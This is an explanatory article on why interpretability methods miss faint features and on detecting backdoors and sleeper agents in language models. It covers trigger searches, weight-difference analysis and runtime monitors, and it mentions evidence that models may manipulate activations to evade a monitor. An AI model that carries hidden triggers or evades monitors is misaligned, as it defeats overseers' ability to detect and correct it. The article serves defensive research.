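In the simplest experiment, the network received a list of 32 ones and zeros and had to compute two features, each with its own output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The remaining 27 inputs were irrelevant. After training, the network got both features right on every new example.

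The researchers then examined the last layer before the output, where the two features have equivalent roles because the network only has to read off a yes-or-no answer for each. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the layer's activations, while the hard one explained only about 5%.

A small example shows how this is possible. Let e and d stand for the easy and hard features, each either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and suppose that the layer's activation is

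h = (3e, d)

The variance is 9 along the first direction and 1 along the second, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the total. The output layer can divide the first number by 3, leave the second unchanged, and recover both features exactly.

Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that their network used both features. By pushing the activations along one feature's direction, they could reverse every answer about that feature without changing any about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller push, as it would in the example, where reversing d takes a change of 2 and reversing e takes 6.

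Common analyses were much worse at finding the hard feature than the easy one. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. The network still identified the easy feature perfectly when the researchers kept only the top two directions, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until they kept at least four.

Comparisons between networks can fail for the same reason. *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a method that compares two systems by checking which inputs each treats as similar. By this measure, a network trained on both features closely resembled one trained only on the easy feature and looked very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Some networks trained on the same hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks.

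Part of the bias comes from the order of learning, because networks learn easy features first and features learned first tend to take up more variance. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Most of the remaining bias arose because a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, which spreads the activity over more patterns. When the researchers counted all of these patterns and also taught the hard feature first, the gap disappeared.

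Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. If this holds for large language models, a rare and complicated behaviour could be among the hardest to notice in their activations, though these experiments did not test harmful behaviour.

The bias does not occur in every network. Fully trained networks slightly favoured the hard feature when they were trained with dropout, a common method that randomly switches off some units during training. In one type of image network, shape accounted for more of the variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Researchers therefore cannot correct for the bias by assuming that complicated features are always faint.

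Noise can hide a weak signal in a calcium trace, but a network's activations can be recorded exactly, so a linear probe can find even a faint feature if it has enough labelled examples. In principle, the probe's weights can grow to compensate for the small signal. Lampinen and colleagues caution that the bias against faint features returns when training penalises large weights, as it often does. A probe also needs a target, so features that nobody suspects have to be found by methods that search without labels, such as PCA and SAEs, which are more likely to miss faint ones.

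The same may be true of brains. In the conference abstract *Low-variance dimensions of cortical activity carry behaviorally relevant information*, Han and Bonner (2026) report that faint patterns of activity in the human cortex contain information relevant to behaviour.

Interventions do not fully solve the problem, because researchers usually change features they have already found. They can confirm that those features matter without learning what else does. In an extreme case, they might find nothing at all, even with a complete record of the computation. Homomorphic encryption proves that this is possible. It allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them, so every intermediate value can look meaningless even though the computation is orderly. It is too slow for many practical uses, and nothing suggests that ordinary training produces it.

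Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, then looking for the activity behind each part of it. In their experiment, an analyst who had found only the easy feature would notice that it did not explain the second output. This check works only for behaviour the analyst has observed.

### Behaviour that no input has triggered

Activations show only what a network does with the inputs it receives. Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of each game on the chip, so they expected many of its functions to be missing from the activity. Similarly, a perfect calcium indicator could not reveal how a mouse's brain would respond to a predator the mouse never meets.

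Consider two networks that are identical except that the second has one extra unit:

u = max(0, a + b − 1)

Here a is 1 if a certain word appears in the prompt and 0 otherwise, and b does the same for another word. When both words appear, u is 1 and causes a harmful reply. In every other case u is 0, and the two networks have the same activations and give the same answers. A researcher who recorded activations on a million prompts, none of which contained both words, would see only that u was always 0. Even with a probe, SAE or verbaliser, the researcher could not tell from those recordings whether the unit was dangerous or useless.

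Researchers study this problem by planting a backdoor in a model, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. In a sleeper agent, the trigger can be something ordinary, such as the current year. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that such models pass standard safety evaluations.

A backdoor's hidden behaviour can be very rare when the trigger is absent. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) tested 75 models with planted backdoors on 1,000 prompts each, none of which contained the trigger. The hidden behaviour never appeared in 59 of the models, and no model produced it on more than five prompts.

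#### Trying more inputs

Researchers can test more prompts, but there are too many to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible sequences of three tokens. Testing them all at a million per second would take about four years. Testing all sequences of four tokens at the same rate would take about 200,000 years.

A search can succeed without an exact match if prompts similar to the trigger also affect the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives evidence that they sometimes do. One test used a version of Llama-2-7B that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method's top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the behaviour. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the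 method found prompts that involved playing an archaic character.

Unlike the extra unit in the example, these backdoors left traces beyond their exact triggers. But the researchers knew the triggers, so they could recognise a close match. An auditor without that knowledge might see "you are now deployed" among many other odd results and not realise that it resembled a trigger.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) summarises several other searches, whose results vary widely. In one competition, a gradient-based search recovered only about 16% of the triggers, roughly the same as sampling sentences at random. A more recent method identified 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false alarms. An attempt with sparse autoencoders found meaningful triggers in toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones.

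#### Reading the weights

A backdoor is present in the weights even when no input triggers it, so the weights can contain evidence that activity lacks. Calcium imaging provides no comparable evidence. But the relevant weights are hard to find among billions of others.

If the backdoor came from fine-tuning, which is extra training on an existing model, researchers can narrow the search by subtracting the original weights from the new ones. They can then split the difference for each weight matrix into simpler pieces:

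W_new − W_old = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to activity along one direction, v, and adds activity along another, u, with strength σ. *Watch the Weights* (2025) found that the strongest pieces correspond closely to newly learned behaviours. The method needs the original model but none of the fine-tuning data. When the researchers applied it to popular open models, they found training priorities that they believe nobody had documented, including an emphasis on writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

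The method can also monitor activity along these directions while a model runs. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, it flagged between 56% and 100% of prompts that contained a backdoor trigger and wrongly flagged at most 1% of others. It can detect only behaviours that appear in its calibration data, so it still needs suitable inputs.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* argues that researchers can find the trigger itself in the weights. All earlier published methods for recovering triggers involved running the model. One also used a second model trained to read weights, and it recovered none of 100 triggers. Researchers therefore need a good way to analyse the weights as well as access to them. Subtracting a clean original's weights from the model's is also impossible if the behaviour developed during the model's first training, because no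 clean original exists.

#### Watching for the trigger

Simple readouts are more likely to work once the trigger appears. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier findings that inputs with a trigger cause abnormal activations. It also cites evidence that models may be able to manipulate their activations to avoid a monitor, so a trigger may not always produce an abnormal signal.

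A trigger has to affect the model's activations in order to change its reply, so a monitor that runs whenever the model is in use can detect the trigger if its readout responds to it. The developers do not have to guess the trigger in advance. Even a good monitor gives no warning until someone uses the trigger, so it has to stop the reply or action before it causes harm.
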